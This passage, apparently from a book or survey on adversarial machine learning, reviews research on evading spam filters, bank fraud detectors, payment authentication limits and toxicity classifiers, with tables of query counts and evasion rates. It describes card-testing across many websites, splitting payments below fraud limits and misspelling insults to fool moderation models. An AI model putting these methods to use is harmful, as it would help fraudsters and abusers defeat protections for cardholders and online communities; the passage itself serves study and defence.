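3. For every other feature, search for the change that flips the verdict. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight.
4. Go back to the ideal item and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the item passes.

Changing one feature is enough, because changing any other would achieve less for the same cost. Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get as close as it likes to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of tests.

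Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, look much safer at first because they have no range of values for an attacker to halve repeatedly. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word worth 0.01 matters only if some combination of other words brings the total to within 0.01 of the cutoff. Finding that combination is as hard as choosing numbers from a long list that add up to an exact total.

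But a spammer doesn't need to know every word's score. In Lowd and Meek's second method, the spammer starts with a message that passes and brings it closer to the ideal one by undoing unnecessary changes and replacing two changes with one wherever the message still passes. Suppose the mortgage advert from earlier, which scores 7, passes with "meeting" (−2), "attached" (−2) and "Thursday" (−1) added. The filter blocks only scores above 3, so the spammer can remove "Thursday" and still pass with a score of 3. If the spammer then finds a word that scores −4, it can replace the other two.

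The method can get stuck. If an advert needs to lose 6 points and has three added words worth −2 each, two words worth −3 each would be better, but the method can't reach them by swapping two words for one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes count equally. If it had more, the best word in the smallest solution would lower the score by more than the two weakest words in the current one combined, and the method would have found that swap.

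### Query counts as a measure of security

Lowd and Meek tried the second method on their two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives medians, except in the last column.

| Words available | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages | Most in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
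| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

No message needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well below the theoretical limit of 2. Cutting the dictionary to 1,000 words reduced the number of tests by about nine tenths and added only a few words to the message. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the method never found a word that flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of emails.

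A query count is a useful measure of security because a defender can convert it into time. At 1,000 test messages a day, 9,000 take nine days and 261,000 take more than eight months. The conversion assumes one sender, but Lowd and Meek suggest in a poster about the work running the tests in parallel. It also leaves out the chance that someone notices a quarter of a million nearly identical messages. The counts are not a minimum, because the method was built to be easy to analyse. The companion study got similar results from the full dictionary with under 70,000 tests.

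Some filters resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An adversary who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. A password works this way, but a mail filter has to accept a huge variety of messages from strangers.

### Evading a filter without copying it

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results beyond linear filters. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filter is convex-inducing if either the items it blocks or the items it passes form a convex region. Linear filters qualify, and so do many anomaly detectors, such as one that passes anything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

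Suppose the blocked region is convex and the adversary wants to minimize the total size of the changes, as before. The adversary picks a total and tests only the items that raise or lower a single feature by that full amount. If the filter blocks all of them, it also blocks every mixture of changes with that total or less, because the mixtures lie between the tested items. If one passes, the total is large enough. Either way, the adversary next tries a total between the highest that failed and the lowest that worked.

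With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 tests. Ten rounds narrow a thousandfold range of possible costs to within 1%, so 20,000 tests are enough. Nelson and colleagues also describe a faster version. The adversary doesn't learn the shape of the whole boundary with either version. Learning it would take an exponential number of tests for convex regions in general.

Other cases are harder. If the passing region is convex, the number of tests grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. That is still polynomial, but the fifth power of 1,000 is 10¹⁵, so an attack proved "efficient" can be impossible to carry out in practice. If the blocked region is convex but the adversary measures the size of a change as straight-line distance, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of features. By the paper's formula, getting within 50% of the smallest change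 that gets through could take over three trillion tests with 100 features. This result offers mail filters little protection, since the sum of changes is a natural way to measure edits to a message.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that Vorobeychik and Li later extended the analysis to efficiently learnable classifiers. If so, efficient learnability, which lets a defender train a filter, also helps the adversary.

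All of these proofs assume that the adversary gets noise-free answers and fully controls the features. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary may know only some of the features and get noisy answers, and has to turn each combination of features into an actual email. Their tests also start from the item the adversary wants to send, so anyone who looks at the tests can easily guess their purpose.

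### When the score is in the email

Proofpoint's Email Protection, an email filter sold to businesses, made part of this search unnecessary by writing its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the filter's model and use it to write emails that scored well. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers who found the flaw used their copy to get past the live system.

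An attacker who has enough messages scored by the filter can train a copy of it, then test any number of drafts on a private computer, where the filter's owner can't see or limit the tests. A count of queries to the real filter therefore leaves out the drafts tested on the copy.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10, for several reasons. The copied score was an interim one from a single engine, MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. MLX deals only with spam, and other methods detect viruses and malware. The product combines several engines, and the vast majority of customers also use a newer one that updates in real time and scores messages differently for each recipient. Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. The attack also relied on bounce messages. If a customer's mail system accepted an email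 for an address that didn't exist and then returned it, the bounce could carry the scores back to the sender. Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a check that rejects email to such addresses instead of accepting it.

The response also concedes that every version of Email Protection was affected. Its phrase "the vast majority" means that some customers relied on MLX without the newer engine. The codes in its severity rating indicate working exploit code and a confirmed report. Customers could remove the score header with "no impact on product effectiveness", so the filter had been giving attackers information it didn't need to send.

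Proofpoint's argument about the interim score seems its weakest. A spammer can learn from any score that tends to rise and fall with the final one. Updating rules every five minutes helps if the updates make the patterns the copy has learned out of date, but Karlberger and colleagues found that much of the vocabulary of spam lasts for months. Scoring by recipient is a better defence, because what a spammer learns from one mailbox may not apply to the next. Proofpoint's response contains no measurements, so it's hard to tell how many of the emails that fooled MLX would have got past the other engines.

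### Testing cards and spreading guesses

Fraudsters who buy stolen card numbers in bulk make small charges to find out which cards still work, a practice called card testing. A small charge is less likely to worry the bank or the cardholder, and an approval shows that the card is live. *Does the Online Card Payment System Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, a doctoral thesis by Ali (2018), notes that banks usually treat larger purchases as more suspicious. Refusals can also be informative. On one website, Ali found that the error message revealed whether the card number itself was valid. Ali reports that attackers used a similar technique to exploit the card details of around 9,000 Tesco Bank customers.

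The usual defence is a limit on failed attempts, but this can fail when attempts are counted separately on each site. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) studied the payment pages of 389 popular websites, using their own cards. Most sites (276) allowed six to ten attempts, which would be strict enough if there were only one site. By spreading their guesses over many sites, the researchers recovered the expiry date and security code of every Visa card they tested.

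These guesses are less efficient than a search for a cutoff. A refusal shows that a security code is wrong but not whether it is too high or too low, so each guess rules out one value instead of half of the remaining values. The attack was practical because different sites checked different details. An expiry date has about 60 possible values and a security code about 1,000. If every site had checked both together, an attacker might have needed 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 guesses. Because some sites checked only the date, the attacker could find the date first and then the code, in at most 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 guesses.

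Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across different websites, while Visa's at the time did not. Mastercard seems to have caught it because it could see all the attempts on a card together, which individual merchants couldn't. The researchers notified 36 sites, and within four weeks eight had made changes, some of which didn't help. Two added an address check, which gave attackers one more detail to guess. Others slowed their responses after repeated failures or limited attempts from one IP address, which an attacker can change much more easily than the card number.

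The 47 sites that used 3-D Secure were safe from this attack. With 3-D Secure, the card's issuer checks the buyer, so it sees attempts from every site that uses the system. Version 2.0 adds a risk check, in which the issuer uses secret rules to decide which purchases go through without interruption and which need a one-time passcode. In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2018) tried to infer these rules from outcomes alone by buying goods from two shops with four British cards. They varied the price ($13 or $406), the country (the UK or Germany) and the data that identified the buyer's browser. The table shows approximate probabilities from the model they fitted to the results.

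| Purchase | Passcode request | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| In the UK, low price, usual browser data | under 5% | under 5% |
| In the UK, with a high price or altered browser data | under 20% | 40–50% |
| In Germany, low price, usual browser data | 20–25% | 50–60% |
| In Germany, with a high price or altered browser data | about 60% | almost certain |

The 64 purchases were enough to show that all three factors mattered, and that the country probably mattered most, but too few to measure the effects precisely. Buying from Germany multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 293. All four cards belonged to one person, so the experiment couldn't show whether issuers treat cardholders differently. Ali and colleagues limited the number of purchases partly because repeated tests can affect how an issuer later treats a card, since the card's history is part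 of the evidence. By contrast, a mail filter with fixed weights gives the same result for the same message every time.

The thesis comes closer to finding actual cutoffs. In tests that imitated the cardholder's computer, with purchases of £1 to £300, one issuer asked for a passcode only for amounts above £200. Another approved purchases from an unfamiliar computer only if they were under £10. If only the amount mattered, nine purchases would be enough to find a limit between £1 and £300 to within £1.

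### Fraud just below the line

Fraudsters have also reportedly found merchants' cutoffs already. Frank on Fraud's *Uh Oh. Fraudsters Find Ways To Exploit Your Fraud Scores* cites Karisse Hendrick, who hosts a podcast about fraud. She said merchants had told her they were getting more chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) on orders "1 or 2 points below the decline threshold" and wanted to know how fraudsters had learned the scoring system.

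This anecdote is second-hand, with no figures or merchant names, and part of it has an innocent explanation. A merchant never gets a chargeback on an order it declined. If the same number of orders arrive at each score, and the share of fraud rises with the score as it should, the most chargebacks will come from just below the cutoff. Suppose the merchant declines orders at 75 and above, and fraud rises from 30 orders in 1,000 at a score of 65 to 60 in 1,000 at 74. Then orders scored 74 will produce the most chargebacks even if nobody is gaming the cutoff.

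The merchant could test between the two explanations by lowering the cutoff from 75 to 70 without telling anyone and watching the orders that score 68 and 69. Fraud at those scores should rise over the following days or weeks if fraudsters are adjusting their orders until they pass, and stay about the same if nobody is searching for the cutoff. Comparing the results with those of similar merchants who left their cutoffs alone would help rule out a general rise in fraud. The merchant could also check whether the fraudulent orders just below the cutoff tend to follow declined attempts with the same card or delivery address.

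If the pattern is real, fraudsters don't need inside knowledge of the scoring to produce it. Someone who changes a declined order a little at a time and stops as soon as it goes through will usually end up just below the cutoff. The same article says fraudsters also block the scripts that collect data for the score. Nate Kharrl, who runs a fraud prevention company, says this lowers scores artificially. Blocking scripts would explain why more fraud gets through, but not why it would cluster within a point or two of the cutoff.

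### When hiding the score helps

Lowd and Meek's results suggest that hiding a filter's numeric score slows spammers down but doesn't stop them. If a spammer can see the exact scores of a linear filter, learning the weights of 1,000 words takes about 1,000 tests, one for each word. With only yes-or-no answers, Lowd and Meek's method needed a median of 9,000 to 25,000 tests, roughly 10 to 25 times as many, to get a message through with close to the fewest possible changes. Hiding the score also protected most of the weights, which matters to a company that doesn't want anyone to copy its model.

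A longer search helps the defender only if something runs out before it ends. The filter might change, the spammer might lose the test accounts, or the bank might block the card. For example, a search that takes 261,000 messages can't fit between two of Proofpoint's five-minute updates, since it would need 870 answers a second. A ten-step search for one cutoff easily could. Secrecy therefore works better for a filter with many features, an attentive owner and a price on every test than for a single limit that anyone can try for free. (Drawing the cutoff at random is a separate defence, which makes each answer less reliable.)

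Secrecy does little against an adversary who doesn't need the live filter, such as one who has a copy of it or who guesses good words from public text.

Hiding scores also makes things harder for honest users. Proofpoint's customers used the score header to see how the filter had rated their mail, and a shopper whose payment fails wants to know which detail to correct. Defenders can sometimes meet these needs without helping attackers as much. A mail system can keep the header for its own staff and strip it from bounces. A payment system can check the expiry date and security code together and refuse the payment without saying which is wrong. An attacker then needs up to 60,000 guesses instead of 1,060, about 57 times as many, but only if every merchant that accepts the card does the same.

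## Splitting and reshaping payments to stay under fraud limits

A payment just below a cutoff gets through but may not be worth much, so a fraudster who has found the cutoff often needs to send several. Splitting one large transaction into several that each stay under a limit is called structuring. American law has long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it makes structuring deposits to avoid the report a crime, even if the money is honestly earned.

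### Limiting each payment, then the total

Suppose a bank holds any transfer of 3,000 or more until the customer confirms it by phone. A thief who has taken over an account wants to move 9,000. One transfer of 9,000 would trigger the check, and so would three of 3,000, but four of 2,250 would not.

The gate fails because the harm adds up across payments, but the check covers only one payment at a time. When the bank set the limit, it accepted that it might lose just under 3,000 without a phone call, but it didn't mean to accept that loss four times in an afternoon. Lowering the limit to 1,000 wouldn't fix this, since the thief could send ten transfers of 900.

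The usual fix is to limit the running total as well. For example, the bank could hold any transfer that would take a customer's total over the past seven days above 5,000.

| Transfer | Amount | Seven-day total if it passes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,250 | 2,250 | pass |
| Second | 2,250 | 4,500 | pass |
| Third | 2,250 | 6,750 | hold |
| Fourth | 2,250 | 6,750 | hold |

This halves the first week's loss, to 4,500. The thief can still send the other two transfers on the eighth day, when the first two no longer count, so the running total mostly delays the rest of the loss. The delay helps a lot if the customer checks the account every few days, but very little if nobody does. The total also has to cover the past seven days rather than a calendar week, because if it restarted every Monday, the thief could send 4,500 on Sunday and another 4,500 the next morning.

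A thief with four stolen accounts could send 2,250 from each, and no customer's total would look unusual. The bank could catch this by also adding up what each recipient gets, but the thief could then split the money among more recipients. Each added total also flags some honest customers. Someone who pays 1,400 in rent, 2,800 to a builder and 900 for a holiday in the same week exceeds a weekly limit of 5,000 by 100.

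The opening example in *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) is that fraudsters might adapt to a detector by replacing one huge transaction with smaller, more frequent ones. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Europe's published limits

Most banks keep their fraud limits secret, but some European limits are public. European Union rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, which means payers must prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Several exemptions depend on the payment amount.

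According to the trade site FF News, an online payment under €30 can skip authentication, but only until the unauthenticated payments on that card add up to €100, or until the fifth such payment. Someone with a stolen card number who split a €300 purchase into ten payments of just under €30 would reach the €100 limit at the fourth. Payments of €5 would stay well below that limit, but the fifth would trigger the check after only €25.

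The card issuer has to count a card's exempt payments. Ravelin, a fraud prevention company, explains that a shop usually can't know the total, because most of the payments went to other shops, so the issuer refuses the exemption when the card has used up its allowance. Mastercard's network could likewise spot guesses spread over many websites, because they all passed through it. A running total works only if whoever keeps it sees every payment or guess. Even then, each card has its own allowance, so a thief with ten cards gets ten allowances.

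Another exemption is for online payments that a risk analysis rates as safe. Here the maximum amount depends on how much fraud the payment company has had. Trust Payments' *Introduction to SCA Exemptions* lists the levels:

| Fraud rate | Largest exempt payment |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13% | €100 |
| Below 0.06% | €250 |
| Below 0.01% | €500 |

Unlike a fixed limit, this one tightens when fraudsters exploit it, though slowly at a big company. A company that handles €100 million of payments can have almost €60,000 of fraud before its limit falls from €250 to €100.

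### Does fraud gather under the limits?

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. For card payments within the area, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it.

Bank transfers showed the opposite pattern, with more fraud among the authenticated ones, though the EBA and ECB don't conclude that authentication fails. Banks tend to require it for large or risky transfers, and many exempt transfers, such as payments between a customer's own accounts, offer a thief little. This selection also affects the card figures, so neither comparison isolates the effect of an exemption.

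The rates for individual exemptions are more informative. The fraud rate for low-value transfers, which should be high if fraudsters were crowding in under the limit, has rounded to 0.000% in every half-year since mid-2022, against 0.001% for all transfers. The rate was about 0.004% for transfers to "trusted beneficiaries", recipients on a list the customer has approved. For transfers of up to €500 exempted by risk analysis, it rose from 0.001% to 0.003% in the second half of 2024. This would make sense if fraudsters ignore an exemption worth €100 at most and look for one that pays better, but one half-year of a rarely used exemption is weak evidence. Vixio's *SCA Significantly Reduces Payment Fraud, EU Report Finds* describes the previous edition as showing higher fraud rates for low-value payments too. The EBA and ECB revise their data and advise against comparing editions.

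These rates group payments by exemption, so they can't show whether fraud is concentrated at €29. Testing that would require counting payments by amount on both sides of the limit. Even then, a cluster just below €30 could be legitimate, because shops often charge €29.99. A better test would use only confirmed fraud and compare countries. FF News gives the British limit as £25, so if fraudsters were fitting their payments to the rules, fraud should cluster just under £25 in Britain and just under €30 in the euro area.

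Fraudsters can also get around the limits without splitting payments. The fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, was about 17 times the domestic rate. The EBA (2025) said that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or trick customers into authenticating fraudulent ones. Tricking the payer accounted for 74% of the value of transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. A customer who believes the fraudster's story will confirm a payment of any size, so the fraudster has no reason to split it.

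### Scores built from a customer's habits

A fixed limit is the same for every customer, but a payment of 2,250 is ordinary for some people and alarming for others, so banks also score each payment against the customer's own history. Typical features are the number and total of payments over the past hour, day, week and month, the difference from the customer's usual amount, and whether the recipient is new. Four transfers of 2,250 to a stranger would look unusual on several of these features at once. A thief has to match that customer's habits to get past such a score.

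Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested how well this might work. They had two sets of real transfers from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15, each from more than 50,000 customers. They trained six detectors on the October to January transfers in the later set and simulated the attacks in February. Each detector flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

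The simulated fraudster had already broken into a customer's account and could see the last month of payments. The recipient was always a new account, so the fraudster could adjust only the amount and the timing. The fraudster chose these by training a surrogate model to stand in for the bank's detector, and sent only the payments that the surrogate rated as legitimate. Attackers could use a copy of Proofpoint's email filter in much the same way.

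The fraudsters had three levels of knowledge, one of them in two versions:

| Setting | Known about the bank's detector | Data for the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Nothing | The older set |
| Black box with data | Nothing | The bank's own training data |
| Grey box | How it turns payments into features | The older set |
| White box | Everything | The bank's own training data |

The fraudsters also came in three types. One type planned 20 payments of €2,500 from each victim, another planned ten payments of €10,000, and the boldest planned five payments of €15,000. The table shows the results for fraudsters who knew nothing about the detector. "Passed" is the share of sent payments that the detector let through, averaged over victims. "Caught" is the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one payment.

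| Detector | 20 × €2,500: passed / caught | 10 × €10,000: passed / caught | 5 × €15,000: passed / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% / 93% | 60% / 84% | 62% / 68% |
| Neural network | 85% / 44% | 89% / 27% | 88% / 22% |
| XGBoost | 80% / 69% | 84% / 49% | 87% / 26% |
| Logistic regression | 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 98% / 5% |
| Active learning | 54% / 100% | 71% / 83% | 84% / 36% |
| Banksealer | 95% / 6% | 81% / 20% | 75% / 26% |

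(A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of trees built one after another. The active learning system trains a random forest on analysts' feedback. Banksealer was the system the bank actually used.)

Carminati and colleagues summarize the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, depending on the detector. Some individual results were lower, including 45% for active learning in the second black-box setting, the lowest.

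### Why more, smaller payments did worse

Splitting the theft into more payments made the bank more likely to notice it with four of the six detectors, because each payment is another chance to get caught. If each payment had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 payments in a series would pass about once in 250 attempts. Splitting helps a thief stay under a limit on single payments, but it can make detection more likely when the score also takes earlier payments into account.

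The 63% also makes the random forest look worse than it was, because averaging over victims gives a victim with one fraudulent payment the same weight as a victim with 20. About €650,000 was stolen in payments of €2,500, which implies that only around 260 of the roughly 940 payments sent, or 28%, got through. The random forest probably caught the longer series.

Carminati and colleagues call five large payments the best strategy because they brought in the most money, but the fraudsters using that strategy also set out to steal €24 million, against €4 million for those making 20 small payments. As a share of the target, the takings against the random forest were 16% with 20 payments, 17% with ten and 34% with five. By this measure, the five large payments did about twice as well as the 20 small ones, rather than about twelve times as well.

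Extra knowledge helped the fraudster little until it was complete. The neural network passed 85% to 89% of payments from fraudsters who knew nothing, and 85% to 93% from those who knew its features. With full knowledge, the evasion rate was 100% against every detector, but only because the fraudster could run the bank's own detector and hold back any payment it would flag. A good detector therefore limits the loss even when the fraudster has a perfect copy of it. With five payments of €15,000 planned per victim, the fraudster could send about a third of them past the random forest, worth €7.7 million, and nearly all of them past logistic regression, worth €23.2 million.

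In Lowd and Meek's spam tests, the more accurate filter was easier to beat once spammers could send test messages. In these fraud tests, the random forest was the most accurate detector on ordinary test data and also among the hardest to evade. It caught 96% of frauds on that data. Logistic regression caught 46% and hardly slowed the fraudsters. Banksealer caught only 11.5% because the researchers kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly flagged payments from abroad, and a fraudster can connect from a domestic address.

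### What synthetic fraud can't settle

The customers' habits in this study are real, but the bank had removed all known fraud from its data before sharing it. Carminati and colleagues therefore invented every fraud, with advice from the bank's experts. They trained the detectors on one set of invented frauds and tested them on another.

The ranking of the detectors is more trustworthy than the percentages, because all six faced the same kinds of invented fraud. A detector trained on years of real cases might catch tricks that the experts didn't think of, and real fraudsters might have tricks of their own. Both sets of payments also came from the same group, so the surrogate's data was an unusually good guide to the target. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that banks have more data and retrain their models regularly, so the study may underestimate real detectors. They also note that the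 attack is dangerous for the attacker and needs a bank's transaction data, which is hard to get. Against the random forest, a black-box fraudster had at best about a one in three chance of finishing a series unnoticed.

The study compared detectors but didn't test any defence designed to stop the attack, such as retraining on the evasive payments. It also doesn't show how long the fraudsters' advantage would last.

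### Learning from refusals

Reading a victim's payment history usually takes malware or stolen bank passwords, which is much more work than buying a card number. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning attack that needs neither this history nor data to train a surrogate model. The attack program proposes a payment, gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not, and shifts its later proposals towards what worked.

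This program tries to steal from its first attempt, unlike a spammer who sends test messages before the real campaign. It has to balance trying new patterns against repeating one that already works. Lunghi and colleagues therefore counted its successes over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. For comparison, they gave a simpler attacker a sample of genuine payments to imitate.

The researchers tested a random forest and a neural network, each with an added rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows some of the success rates. In the simulated rows with hidden features, the attacker couldn't see or change the history of the card or the shop's terminal. In the real rows, the researchers randomly picked which features were hidden and which were fixed (visible to the attacker but not changeable).

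| Data | Detector | Features the attacker can't control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated | Random forest | Card and terminal history, hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated | Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated | Neural network | Card and terminal history, hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
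| Real | Random forest | A quarter fixed, half hidden | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real | Neural network | A quarter fixed, half hidden | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated data, the two detectors caught nearly the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, yet the neural network was far easier to beat. Again, accuracy on past fraud would not have revealed this weakness. The random forest was also harder to beat in the Italian researchers' study, and this agreement is probably the most useful result of both papers for someone choosing a detector.

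In the second row, the random forest held the attacker to 28% even after 4,000 attempts, because its score depended mostly on things the attacker couldn't reach, such as the hidden history. The neural network had the same features available but let through 97%, so collecting these features only helps if the detector relies on them. Lunghi and colleagues say they are now working on training detectors to prioritize features that attackers can't control or don't know.

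The success rates leave out the large cost of the cards. In the first row, a 15% success rate over 300 attempts means 45 successes and 255 refusals, and the simulated bank can block the card when it refuses a payment. A gang would need hundreds of cards before the attack became profitable.

The tests also leave out much of what makes a real bank hard to attack. Lunghi and colleagues used equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments, although real fraud is rare. Their attacker learned the result of every attempt immediately, and the detector never changed. The real data are card payments from September 2013, scrambled to hide what each feature means, so the researchers had to choose at random which features the attacker could change. In practice, a fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but not the card's history, and a random choice can't capture that difference. Lunghi and colleagues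 say the attack is no immediate threat to any real system.

### How payments differ from text

A spammer can add a hundred innocent words to an advert without changing what it sells. A fraudster can't pad a payment this way, because it has only an amount, a time, a recipient and a few other details, and the amount is what the fraudster wants. Cutting a transfer from 2,250 to 250 may well lower its score, but the fraudster then gets 2,000 less.

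The other features are hard to control because many are sums and averages over earlier payments. Carminati and colleagues tried standard methods from image recognition, which adjust an input's features until a model classifies it differently. Two of the three methods fooled a neural network at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest. Many of the altered frauds also couldn't exist as real payments. For example, a method might set a weekly total lower than the total for the last day of that week. An attacker who works for the bank might be able to enter such numbers directly, but a thief with a customer's password can change the totals only by making payments.

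Feedback is also slower and less reliable than in email. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, a discussion paper without experiments, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out that investigators may block a card some time after the bank has accepted a payment. A fraudster who sees an approval therefore can't be sure that the pattern is safe to repeat. The bank may also be updating its model, so the feedback may be out of date by the time it arrives.

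Delayed reporting also hurts the bank, because a fraudulent payment looks legitimate until someone reports it, and it counts towards the customer's averages. A few modest thefts can therefore make the next one look more normal. If the bank retrains its model on payments that it wrongly accepted, the evasion also becomes poisoning, because it corrupts the training data. Carminati and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

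Fraudsters do have one advantage over spammers. Spam has to get past the filter and then persuade a reader, so a garbled message fails even if it arrives. But investigators see only a small share of payments, so a fraudulent one can look absurd to a person as long as its score keeps it out of that share.

Perhaps the biggest difference from spam is that a bank can close the account. A spammer whose test message fails can send another for almost nothing. A fraudster whose payment fails may lose the card, and an account with a long, ordinary history takes years to build unless the fraudster buys one. Query counts from spam research therefore don't carry over directly to payment fraud. Most fraudsters couldn't afford the ten thousand tests that a spammer would find merely tedious if each test used up a card.

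However, the protection depends on the price of cards. Lunghi and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that attackers with an unlimited supply could use each card once while they study the detector, so it would not matter whether the bank blocked each card afterwards. They leave open how many cards would make the threat realistic.

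## Posting close to the line in content moderation

When a social network takes down someone's post, they can usually post another for free, as a spammer can. One way to keep the next post up is evasion, such as misspelling an insult so that its score drops. A quite different way is to post something provocative that the rules only just allow, such as a photo that is suggestive but not nude.

A better filter would catch the disguised insult, because any reader can see that it breaks the rules, but even a perfect filter would pass the suggestive photo, because it complies with them. If toning the photo down also made it less harmful, its author wasn't gaming the threshold. Platforms still worry about such posts because they may attract more attention than anything else on the site.

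### Misspelled insults

The best-known early tests of disguise used Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Anyone could type a comment into a demonstration page and see its score immediately, and publishers could show commenters their scores as they typed. An adversary could therefore get exact scores, which are the most useful kind of feedback.

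In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting comments from Perspective's website and misspelled the insults or broke them up with dots or spaces. The comments' toxicity scores fell from 0.79–0.91 to 0.02–0.20. A misspelling that worked in one comment also worked in others, so an adversary could collect them in a dictionary and reuse them.

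The researchers also found the opposite mistake. When they added "not" to the same comments, most no longer insulted anyone, but the scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84. Perspective's scores evidently depended more on the insulting words than on the meaning of the sentence, which would explain why hiding those words worked so well.

Nine comments altered by hand show that disguise can work, but not how often. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the same misspellings a year later and got much higher scores because Perspective had changed. They then removed the spaces from each comment and added "love", which worked on all nine. Pajola's master's thesis behind the paper, *Hate Speech Detection* (2018), also gives separate scores for some of the changes.

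| Version of the nine comments | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Insults misspelled or broken up, 2017 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Original, 2018 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| The 2017 alterations again, 2018 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Common words added, 2018 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Spaces removed, 2018 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Spaces removed and "love" added, 2018 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Removing the spaces gave six of the nine comments exactly the same score, 0.51, probably because Perspective treated each run-together comment as one unknown word and gave it a default score. Adding a single friendly word then brought every comment below 0.40, the cutoff under which Perspective labelled comments as unlikely to be toxic.

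### Seven hate speech models

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate speech models from earlier research, two that read text as short sequences of characters and five that read it as words. They altered the hateful posts in each test set and measured the models' F1 scores. The F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags, and a perfect model scores 1.

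The table shows five of the models. The first number in each pair is the F1 score on the altered posts. The second is the score after adversarial training, in which the researchers added altered copies of the training posts and retrained the model.

| Model | No changes | Typos | Spaces added | Spaces removed | 10–50 common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.68 |
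| Simple neural network, characters | 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.72 |
| Recurrent neural network, words | 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.68 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, words | 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.64 → 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.48 → 0.44 |

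Typos do less damage to a character model than to a word model because much of the word survives. "Horrible" contains six three-letter sequences, and the misspelling "horrilbe" keeps three of them ("hor", "orr" and "rri"). A word model whose training data did not include "horrilbe" can only treat it as an unknown word.

Removing the spaces turns a whole post into one unknown word, so every word model failed completely. A character model loses only the sequences that mark where words begin and end. The model's owner can also strip the spaces from all posts, in training and in use, so that adding or removing them makes no difference. Doing so lowered the F1 score on ordinary posts by at most 0.03.

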